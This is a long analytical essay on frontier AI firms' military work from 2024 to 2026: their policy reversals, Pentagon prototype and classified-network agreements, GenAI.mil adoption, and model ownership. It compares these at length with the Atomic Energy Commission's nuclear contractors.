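The firms mostly explained themselves by appealing to democracy and competition with China. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a newspaper article in July 2024 that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. OpenAI wrote in October that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development", and Google used almost the same words when it dropped its weapons pledge. Clegg warned that China and other competitors were investing heavily in their own open models.

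This argument only weakly explains why the rules changed when they did. OpenAI already said it was working for everyone's benefit while its ban was in force, and China was already a competitor. When the company first had to explain the deletion, in January 2024, it cited clarity and cybersecurity tools, and the larger argument came months later.

The democratic purpose may still be sincere. Anthropic kept its limits on weapons when it opened Claude to intelligence agencies. In 2026 it gave up Pentagon business rather than drop two remaining restrictions, which a company interested only in sales probably would not have done.

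Money is an obvious motive, and by October 2024 OpenAI was seeking Pentagon business, but the direct sums were modest. Even the prototype agreements of July 2025, at up to $200 million each, were a small fraction of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Still, a large customer can be worth more than its first contract, particularly to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell the cloud computing that AI runs on.

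Meta's interest was different because it gives Llama away. Clegg expected one set of open models to become a worldwide standard, as the Linux operating system had, and wanted that set to be American. Meta would benefit if the standard were Llama. Meyer (2024) linked the announcement to a possible fight over export controls. Open-source encryption software can fall under American export restrictions unless it is publicly available with no limits on redistribution, and Meta would not want the government to treat AI the same way. Pentagon use of Llama might help Meta argue that open models serve national security.

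The technology had also improved. In November 2023 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, said most of the available AI systems of this kind were not "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Six months later Microsoft had GPT-4 running on its top-secret cloud. A person familiar with Anthropic's thinking similarly told Axios that the company later expanded because models had become more capable and reliable. These improvements help explain why firms had something to sell in 2024, but better models alone do not make a weapons pledge obsolete.

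Pressure from rivals fits the timing best. Meta's announcement and Anthropic's deal with Palantir came within days of each other, OpenAI joined Anduril about a month later, and Google dropped its pledge two months after that. Once analysts could use GPT-4 on a classified network, a competitor that stayed away lost a customer without keeping AI out of the military. Google came close to making this argument in 2025, when it said it would consider whether a project needed custom development or only "general purpose, widely-available technology".

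The firms may also have moved together because they were responding to the same events. On October 24, 2024, the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, and OpenAI said the same day that the memorandum could lead to more work for the government. Donald Trump then won the presidential election. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google changed its principles a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. The public record does not show how much these events influenced the companies' decisions. Most likely, a willing customer and usable models made military work attractive, and each firm found it harder to refuse as the others accepted.

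Unlike DuPont in 1942, none of the AI firms had to be persuaded to work with the government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and others have compared the arrival of AI to that of nuclear weapons, but this time there was no general mobilization. The AI firms largely sought the work themselves and announced their military partnerships in press releases. DuPont's reluctance had also given it bargaining power, and the government needed the company badly enough to protect it from losses. Firms competing for the same customer have less power to insist on terms, as Anthropic discovered in 2026.

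### Objections from staff and outsiders

Critics of OpenAI's change included Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems. She told The Intercept that the old policy clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law". Much weapons development is legal, so obeying the law would not prevent it. Khlaaf also expected the errors and biases of language models to make military operations less precise and cause civilian deaths.

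Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, questioned whether a ban on weapons alone can mean much. Suchman argued that a weapon depends on the command systems around it, so a company that contributes to those systems cannot honestly claim to have no part in weapons. This argument is stronger for software that helps choose targets than for travel forms or translation. OpenAI's October statement gave translation and logistics as examples of work it might do, but its deal with Anduril two months later was much closer to the kind of work Suchman criticized.

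Some OpenAI employees raised similar doubts after the Anduril announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports, based on internal messages seen by the Washington Post, that some asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of playing down the implications of working with a weapons manufacturer. Others supported the partnership.

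Executives replied that the project was only for defense, that democratic governments needed the best technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Altman said the company was proud to help protect people who risk their lives for the country. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. The executives had not explained how they would limit the model to defensive use.

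Google employees objected to its military work before the company changed its principles. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at its AI laboratory DeepMind, about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME. They were reacting to reports that Google sold cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the laboratory's leaders that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google's 2018 principles, which did not rule out military customers, had since replaced that promise, and its cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to governments.

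The signatories wanted Google to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using its cloud, cut off military access to DeepMind's models, and set up a body to prevent such use. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff in June that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms. Several Google workers doubted that the company could check whether customers complied, since for privacy reasons it sees little of what government customers do on its systems. By August, three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands.

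Google's removal of its weapons pledge in February 2025 drew more outside criticism. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to Google that its announcement had barely acknowledged the change. Google publicly defended the change by arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies now had their own frameworks for it, and that companies in democracies should support national security.

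Staff protest worked in 2018, when Google let the Maven contract lapse and adopted the pledge, but it achieved much less once Google's competitors were selling to the Pentagon too. Fortune (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against a new agreement with the Pentagon, and DeepMind workers turned to the Communication Workers Union to try to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed similar agreements.

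## The Pentagon's AI contracts of 2025 and classified-network agreements of 2026

In 2024, AI firms mostly reached military users through partners such as Palantir and Microsoft. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements directly with four of the firms. It signed with OpenAI in June, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million.

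### Large ceilings and small commitments

A ceiling is the most the government can pay under an agreement as it stands, but the government does not have to pay that much. The obligation, which is the money an agency legally commits to the contractor, is a firmer figure. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists obligations of $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, the name under which xAI's award appears. The Pentagon had obligated the same amount to OpenAI in June.

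At signing, the Pentagon had committed about $8 million to the four firms, or one percent of their combined contract ceilings. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option.

Small first commitments are common in government contracting. The same day's notice includes a $464 million contract to maintain an Air Force base in Oklahoma, for which the Air Force obligated $15,000. But that contract runs to 2031, while the Pentagon expected the AI firms to finish in about a year, by July 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted OpenAI's short schedule with those of other large Pentagon technology contracts, some of which spread their totals over a decade.

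The agreements were longer than the official estimates. Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, and *HQ08832590014*, a page on HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contract records, gives an end date of July 14, 2027. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end on June 15, 2026, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, but the parties later extended it by a year.

At the end of March 2026, that record still showed only about $2 million obligated to OpenAI, although the company had agreed a month earlier to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon may have paid for that work in some other way, and the public records are incomplete or hard to search. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command, visible only after logging in to a federal website, and called it OpenAI's largest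 public payout from the federal government. If so, the company's visible payments were still very small compared with its contract ceiling.

### Fewer rules than an ordinary contract

All four awards were other transaction agreements for prototypes. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding but flexible agreements that let the Pentagon fund research and prototypes without following all the regulations for traditional contracts.

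The records for OpenAI and Anthropic show that neither company had to follow the federal cost accounting standards, which govern how contractors charge their expenses to the government. Neither had to submit a subcontracting plan, in which a large contractor normally explains how it will share work with small businesses. A commercial software company can therefore sign such an agreement without first setting up the kind of accounting department that a weapons maker has.

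Critics think the Pentagon gives up too much. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) reports one expert's view that these agreements cut red tape but are also ideal for sweetheart deals. HigherGov lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards as competed, which somewhat weakens that concern. Still, four leading firms received awards with the same ceiling and the same first commitment, so the competition did little to distinguish them.

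### What the firms agreed to deliver

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), said that the firms would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. In an example from Breaking Defense, ordinary generative AI can suggest a vacation itinerary and hotels, while an agent can also book the rooms with the traveler's credit card. The military had already tried agents for staff work, but it severely restricted projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization.

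The contracts defined the work loosely. According to the documents The Intercept obtained, the prototypes could serve almost any part of the armed forces, from logistics to intelligence and combat. Anthropic planned to look for promising uses with the Pentagon and then build prototypes with models trained further on military data. OpenAI focused more on administrative operations.

The firms also agreed to advise the Pentagon. Their engineers and policy staff would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, and would forecast the risks of upcoming models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Google would brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

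Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers about unreleased models, since they know things that nobody else can easily find out, but it would need someone else to check their answers.

Nobody outside the program can tell which prototypes the firms finished. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions. Most of what is known about military use of the firms' models concerns access gained outside these contracts.

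The best-known route is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Claude in the bombing of Iran in 2026, including to identify targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren.

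Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories that the University of California ran for the Commission, was also expanding access to Claude in July 2025. Anthropic said more than 10,000 scientists and other staff would be able to use it, for research that included nuclear deterrence. Livermore is still owned by the government and run under contract, and it bought its AI from a commercial supplier.

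### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its general portal for staff, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The platform handles data up to Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join the platform, but it did not become available until August 31, when Grok was also added. Vincent reports that the Pentagon had also planned to add Claude but dropped the plan because of its dispute with Anthropic.

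About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of Donald Trump's second term, in January 2025, some of them with models that military laboratories had built. By May 1, 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil alone. By the start of July, the total was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

The September figures are harder to reconcile. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham (2026)) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's all-time total. Mazol may have repeated the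 July number.

These totals are weak evidence of how much work the models do. The Pentagon said in May that users had entered "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Even 99 million would average fewer than four a week for each of the 1.3 million users, though many had probably joined late in that period. Mazol's figure of half a million daily users is better evidence that GenAI.mil has become part of ordinary office work.

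The Pentagon also counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May. Yet an official who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September complained that they could not build agents there, connect the platform to other software or use it inside an email inbox. Access may differ between offices, and some of the agents may be little more than saved instructions. Another official, who was enthusiastic about AI, refused to see any staff work that had not gone through it at least once, a rule that raises the number of users whether or not it improves the work.

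A shortage of computing power could limit further growth. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that neither the department nor industry had enough. He wanted the department to match the size of the model to each job, which would reduce the cost of running them.

### Eight companies for the classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later. The agreements covered Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

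The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies, using the term loosely. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, were known mainly or partly for training the most capable models. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly as suppliers of cloud computing, which Google also sells.

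Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, and Nvidia backs it. The company was developing open models like Meta's Llama but had not yet released one, according to TechSpot. It was reportedly seeking investment at a $25 billion valuation.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department wanted open models, proprietary models and the infrastructure to run them so that it would not depend on one supplier again, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Anthropic was not one of the eight because it would not accept the Pentagon's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose.

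The eight companies in the announcement were at different stages of agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI and xAI had already reached agreements on classified work in February. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were under contract while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when each model would become available or how much, if anything, it was paying. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had full authorization.

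Some of the work still moved quickly. By September the Pentagon had replaced Claude in Maven, and Michael said that users there preferred ChatGPT and found Grok much faster than either ChatGPT or Claude. He was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so his comparison was not neutral. The rollout was less complete elsewhere, and Mazol still described spreading frontier models across the secret and top-secret networks as a future step.

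Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the expansion long overdue. Much of the work on classified networks consists of forms, briefing papers and talking points, and Kahn thought several models would let users compare their accuracy and speed. But she wanted the Pentagon to train people not to trust the answers too readily.

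In a July 6 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond the permission for "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, an explanation of any differences between them, and the reasons for choosing a company with no released model. She also objected that the Pentagon had cited only the amount of use as evidence of success. This objection is largely fair. The Pentagon did claim in its announcement that staff had cut many tasks from months to days, but it gave no example.

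The Pentagon's spending since then is also hard to determine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calculated that nine AI-related companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. It chose companies that had received recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in one that had. The total covers all of their defense business, so it doesn't show how much the Pentagon pays for frontier models. The expansion of GenAI.mil in August added suppliers but did not clarify that amount.

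### The agreements beside the Commission's contracts

The Commission's operating contracts generally lasted longer than the AI firms' prototype agreements, which run for two years. In 1951, for example, the Commission extended General Electric's contract at Hanford by five years. The Pentagon has not announced how long the May 2026 agreements last. A plutonium plant needed the same experienced staff year after year. Shorter terms suit AI because the leading model can, according to Michael, change every month.

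The contracts also called for different work. General Electric had to run a particular plant to make plutonium, while the AI firms had to find uses for models they had already built and adapt the models to those uses. In both cases the government could not specify all the work in advance, so the Commission changed production targets as its needs changed, and the Pentagon amended its agreements to add deliverables.

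The uncertainty led the Commission and the Pentagon to pay in opposite ways. The Commission reimbursed its contractors' costs, while the Pentagon's notices describe the 2025 awards as "fixed amount" agreements, under which the AI firms receive agreed sums whatever they spend. The firms can accept this more easily because they do not have to recover the cost of training a model from one military customer. The prices of the May 2026 agreements are not public.

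The Commission also had to approve many of its contractors' ordinary business decisions, including larger subcontracts and high salaries. The published parts of the AI agreements give the Pentagon no similar power over AI firms. It mainly approves the product's entry into military systems. A model needs an accredited computing environment, and the OpenAI engineers who help officials use it on classified networks need security clearances. The extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also require testing before anyone uses AI in autonomous weapons, but this requirement applies to the military system and does not restrict how OpenAI runs its business.

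The parts of these agreements that the public cannot read may provide for more supervision. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment. That section could concern the Pentagon's oversight of OpenAI, OpenAI's oversight of its model, or both. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' agreements on classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) quotes one term of Google's agreement that denies the company any right to veto lawful government decisions.

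The contractors' reports to the government are a clear example of how the relationship has changed. The Commission's operators submitted monthly financial statements. The AI firms instead brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what coming models may do. These briefings could help officials understand the technology, but they provide little information about its cost. The Brennan Center also doubts that the Pentagon always has the data to monitor the performance of proprietary AI.

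Even the released text is not fully reliable. One version of OpenAI's agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military user's request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that this version was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the document was an early draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

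## Who owns the technology and who pays for it

The government owned the plant that General Electric ran at Hanford, whereas an AI firm owns the model it sells access to. Congress settled ownership of nuclear technology by law. No such law covers AI models, so the Pentagon has to negotiate for the rights it wants, and its policies are inconsistent about which rights to seek.

### State property under the 1946 Act

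The U.S. Congress gave the Commission title to all fissionable material. The Commission could let researchers, hospitals and license holders possess some of it without owning it, but nobody could receive enough for a bomb. The Commission had to take back material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material for a purpose not stated in their application.

A company could mine uranium and own the ore, but it needed a license to transfer any significant quantity. The Commission owned uranium once a plant had enriched it, and plutonium from the moment a reactor produced it. The Commission also set the compensation for property it took. An owner who thought the amount too low received half of it and could sue for more.

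A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for some years, in return for publishing it. The government wanted to keep bomb-making methods secret and could not let a private owner block their use, so the Act abolished patents on inventions useful solely for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material.

Many inventions also had other uses, and their patents remained valid only for those uses. A company with a patent on a better valve, for example, could charge an oil refinery for using it but not a plutonium plant. Inventors had to report anything useful for weapons or fissionable material to the Commission, generally within 60 days, unless they had already applied for a patent. They could then ask a Patent Compensation Board for an award. The board considered how novel and useful the invention was and how much of the research behind it had been federally funded.

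The Act allowed patents on civilian uses of atomic energy but weakened them. If the Commission found that wider use of an invention would serve the Act's purposes, it could use the invention and let its licensees do the same for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order them to stop. An operator such as General Electric or Union Carbide therefore could not use patents to keep competitors out of the weapons program.

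### What Congress relaxed in 1954

David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, attacked the government's monopoly a few months after resigning in 1950. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, quotes his complaint in Collier's that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state". Lilienthal wanted Congress to repeal the 1946 Act so that industry could develop atomic power.

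Congress partly relaxed government ownership in 1954, when it allowed companies to own reactors under license. The U.S. Code (2010) keeps this exception and makes the government the sole owner of all production facilities except small research plants, licensed plants, and those of a corporation that Congress later created to enrich uranium.

The fuel remained government property for another ten years. The Commission thought it impractical to let a company own a reactor but not its fuel, and most of industry agreed. Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment maker Babcock and Wilcox, warned that the rule would discourage investors. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the joint committee kept the rule because members sensed that Congress would never let private owners hold enough material to make weapons.

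The new law also narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful only in atomic weapons, so a company could patent an improvement to a power reactor. But under the U.S. Code's *Patents and Inventions* subchapter, an atomic invention made under a Commission contract still belongs to the Commission unless the Commission waives its rights.

Congress argued at length over patents on civilian inventions. The joint committee's bill would have dropped the special rules for these patents at once. President Dwight Eisenhower and the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, objected that the few companies with Commission contracts had a head start and might monopolize the new industry. Congress agreed to compulsory licensing for five years. Under the version in the U.S. Code's *Nonmilitary utilization* section, the Commission can order a patent owner to license an invention only after a hearing and only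 if the invention is of "primary importance" in the field.

### From government work to reactor sales

Compulsory licensing could make a company share its patents but not its engineers' experience. While the 1946 Act was in force, a government contract was the main way to acquire that experience. In 1946, the manufacturers Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers sent young engineers to Oak Ridge to work on what would have been the first power reactor. The Commission canceled the project the next year, but the engineers had already worked on a technology that most of American industry could not legally see.

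Other companies wanted the same access. In 1950 Monsanto offered to build reactors at its own expense that would generate electricity and make plutonium to sell to the government. The Commission responded with a program, announced in January 1951, that let companies send security-cleared staff to study its reactor data and report on whether a commercial plant was feasible. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical formed one team, and other utilities and manufacturers followed. The program reduced the contractors' advantage, but companies learned less from studying the data than they would have from building a reactor.

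Westinghouse benefited most directly. At the Bettis laboratory, it developed the Navy's submarine reactor, which used ordinary water under pressure to carry away heat. A prototype on land generated power in May 1953. The Commission then chose Westinghouse to design a power station of the same type at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. According to Mazuzan and Walker, even this relatively proven design cost more than private industry would spend, so the Commission funded the project and kept ownership of the reactor. The local utility, Duquesne Light, owned the turbine and generator, ran the plant, and paid the Commission for the steam.

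Shippingport gave water-cooled reactors a large commercial advantage over rival designs. Westinghouse could offer utilities a type of reactor it had built twice with public money, first for the Navy and then for the Commission.

General Electric took a less direct path to commercial reactors. In the late 1940s its researchers at Knolls were studying a breeder, a reactor that makes more fissionable material than it consumes, but they expected to build one only in the distant future. The reactors the company later sold to utilities used a different design, in which water boils inside the reactor. One of them was at the Dresden plant near Chicago, which opened in 1960. Argonne, a Commission laboratory, had done the early experiments on that design, so General Electric mostly gained trained people and general experience from its own government work. By 1954 it had an atomic products division,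 whose general manager told Congress that the industry could grow under heavy regulation if the rules were clear.

### Who owns a military AI model

AI technology has mostly moved from the civilian market to the military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented this as an advantage in a January 2026 memorandum. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a study of the Pentagon's AI buying by the lawyer Trope, quotes Hegseth's plan to "leverage the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in American AI. The Pentagon saves the cost of developing the models but does not own them.

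Practical control of a model depends on how it is delivered. Officials using a hosted service send the model questions without having access to its weights, whereas the Pentagon can hold and change the weights of an open model such as Llama. The legal position also varies. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, a firm with its own Pentagon contract has different leverage from one whose model is part of another contractor's product.

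The 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, which do not have to include the standard federal clauses on rights in software and data, so the Pentagon had to negotiate each right it wanted.

The Pentagon's experience with weapons gives it reason to ask for extensive rights to the technology it buys. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 cargo planes at government depots but lacked rights to the necessary technical data, which some suppliers refused to provide. When the government lacks such rights, the manufacturer can charge for repairs and upgrades without facing a competitor. Trope describes a long shift in Pentagon policy since then, away from 2001 guidance that told officials to acquire only the rights they absolutely needed. For software in general, Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* now tells program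 managers to negotiate, where practicable, for source code, data sets and everything else needed to run and test the product.

In August 2025 the Pentagon published separate guidance on AI. According to the guidance, a program should work out how to secure rights to the training data, weights and documentation if it plans to maintain systems without depending on the contractor, retrain models on new data, or transfer them to other military platforms or to allies.

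Trope counts nine references to retraining in the 15-page guidance and objects that it never makes clear whether the developer, the Pentagon or a competing company would do it. Few AI firms would willingly hand their weights to a competitor, and most treat a model as a "black box" that customers can use but not open.

Control over retraining also affects what a model can do. In Trope's example, the Pentagon buys a model for aerial reconnaissance and later retrains it to select targets for an armed drone, a use the developer may have thought the contract prohibited. Trope interprets the guidance as being more about changing models' behavior than repairing them. This may overstate the difference, because the relevant passage lists both maintaining and modifying a model. But both require the same technical access, so a firm that grants access for maintenance can rely only on the contract to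 prevent modification.

The Pentagon has a good case for wanting this access. A model's accuracy can decline as data from the field changes, and a supplier that is busy, bankrupt or unwilling may not fix it when a military unit needs it to. The developers can reply that they paid to develop the model, that a copied set of weights is almost impossible to take back, and that they know best how retraining might damage the model's safeguards.

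The disagreement depends partly on how long the military will keep each model. An aircraft can stay in service for decades, and its owner must be able to repair it throughout. But Hegseth's memorandum called for the latest AI models to be available within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon replaces its models that often, it has little need for the right to repair old ones. The right is worth more if the supplier refuses to provide a successor, or if the model is built into a weapon and replacing it would mean testing the whole system again.

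### A civilian agency's attempt at a standard clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, tried to write general rules for AI purchases in 2026. The government normally receives only the rights in a company's ordinary commercial license when it buys through GSA's standing contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), but GSA's first draft would have changed that.

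Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a firm would have kept its base model, but the government would have owned its own data and any "custom development", including models the firm had fine-tuned (trained further) for the government. The firm would have had to delete its copies at the end of the contract. According to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the government would also have received a license to use the whole system for any lawful purpose, whatever the firm's commercial terms.

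Ownership is hard to divide this way. The draft let a firm keep its earlier technology, but a fine-tuned model is generally the base model with some of its weights changed. Unless the firm stores the changes separately, it cannot deliver the government's part without also delivering its own.

GSA softened its terms after industry objected. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that under the June revision firms would keep their models, would not have to disclose weights or source code, and would license the system only for the work in the contract. GSA issued the final clause in October. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it overrides conflicting commercial terms when it applies, but it also widened the definition of the background material that belongs to the contractor. The clause does not govern the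 Pentagon's own AI agreements, but the episode suggests that AI suppliers can resist terms that the Commission could have imposed by law.

GSA's June revision kept the first draft's ban on firms training their models on government data. A similar restriction would have hurt Westinghouse, which could build a business on what it learned from a Navy reactor. Under GSA's terms, an AI firm could not use an agency's documents to improve the model it sells to other customers. Its engineers would still learn what officials need and where the model fails, which a data clause can do little to prevent.

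### The money compared

Each of the 2025 Pentagon agreements had a ceiling of $200 million. Spread over two years, that is at most $100 million a year for each firm, or $400 million for all four. Lockheed Martin's Pentagon contracts were worth $44.5 billion in fiscal 2022, or about $122 million a day, which is more than the yearly maximum for one AI firm.

The sums are also small for the firms. In June 2025, when OpenAI received its award, it said its revenue was running at $10 billion a year. The full $200 million ceiling would have added 2 percent to that, and the company has grown a great deal since. Anthropic's $200 million ceiling is about 0.05 percent of the $380 billion at which investors valued the company by early 2026.

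In a personal blog post, Dubach estimates that government work brings in 5 percent of OpenAI's revenue and 2 percent of Anthropic's, compared with 92.5 percent of Lockheed Martin's. A personal blog is weak evidence for such precise figures, but even if the AI firms' true shares were several times larger, they would still be far below Lockheed Martin's.

The Pentagon's payments are even smaller compared with the money going into data centers and chips, much of which comes from the large cloud companies. Hegseth's phrase "hundreds of billions" implies at least $200 billion, and a year's payments to all four firms at the ceiling would equal only 0.2 percent of that minimum. The Pentagon did not try to finance this technology through these agreements, and could not have done so with agreements of this size.

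The Commission financed its own technology. In the early 1960s its operations cost about $2.7 billion a year. Consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since then, making that roughly $29 billion today, about 70 times the yearly maximum under the four AI agreements. Even Rocky Flats, a fairly small weapons plant, had cost about $43 million by 1953. That is more than $500 million in today's money, more than the combined ceilings of two AI firms' agreements.

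These totals cover different things. The Commission's budget paid for a whole industry, including laboratories and raw materials. The 2025 ceilings leave out whatever the Pentagon pays for AI through Palantir, Microsoft and other partners, and the undisclosed terms of the May 2026 agreements. Including those would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

Most of the money the Commission paid an operator went to wages and suppliers, and only the fee, if there was one, could become profit. When the graphite in Hanford's reactors swelled, the government bore the loss. By contrast, an AI firm's investors bear the loss if an expensive new model disappoints, but they also keep the gains if it succeeds.

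### Whether private money makes the firms independent

A company that earns 2 percent of its revenue from the government can afford to lose that revenue. During their dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company would help it move to other suppliers in an orderly way if they could not agree. Lockheed Martin could hardly make the same offer, because it depends on government contracts.

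But some of the Commission's operators did not depend on government money either. DuPont earned its money from chemicals and nylon, yet it still took on Savannah River, a job it had not wanted. Lockheed Martin depends almost entirely on the government but still has considerable bargaining power, because the Pentagon can buy fighters from few other companies. So the source of a company's income does not reliably predict how far it can resist the government.

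Who owns the technology matters more than who pays for it. The government owned the Hanford reactors, so General Electric could take over running them from DuPont, but the government cannot hand Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI in the same way. This gives an AI firm leverage over the government, but only while its model is clearly better than its competitors' or difficult to replace. The Pentagon reduced that leverage in May 2026 by signing up eight companies at once.

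Critics of the Pentagon's reliance on the industry think the firms still have too much power. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces that power to a decades-long shift toward private suppliers of military technology. In October, Toh and Mullins doubted that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. But the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude date from March, and the Pentagon's technology chief said most of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September.

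The government can also pressure a firm through means other than its Pentagon income. Trope explains that a supply chain risk designation can keep a company out of subcontracts at every level of a defense project, as well as contracts of its own. The company could therefore lose sales to other Pentagon contractors, which could be worth far more than its direct sales to the government. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on priority for defense orders, to make Anthropic supply its model without restrictions. Trope notes that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

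AI firms also depend on the state in ways that nearly every large manufacturer does. They need advanced chips, and federal export rules limit where those chips can go, which affects where the firms can build data centers. The same rules help the firms by holding back Chinese competitors. New data centers also need construction permits and a great deal of electricity, but state and local authorities and private utilities control much of this, so a hostile federal official could not easily block it. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to its procurement and emergency powers rather than to export rules or permits.

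Some of the private money behind frontier AI firms comes from companies that also sell to the Pentagon. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, both sell it cloud computing. If an AI firm has a dispute with the Pentagon, its investors and the companies that run its models may therefore have their own defense business to protect.

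## Clearances, secrecy and guarded sites

Congress put the nuclear plants and their research results under government control partly for security, according to Buck. The security rules also affected whom a company could employ on the work, what scientists could publish and, in one case, which union could represent a contractor's employees.

AI firms accept similar rules for their classified work. Federal law requires very little of the rest of their business, including the research that produces new models.

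### Information secret from the start

Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret unless an official decides otherwise. The 1946 Act applied the term to all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission had decided it could safely publish. An engineer at a private company who worked out a better way to enrich uranium therefore produced a secret, even if no official had seen the calculation. Lawyers later called such information "born secret".

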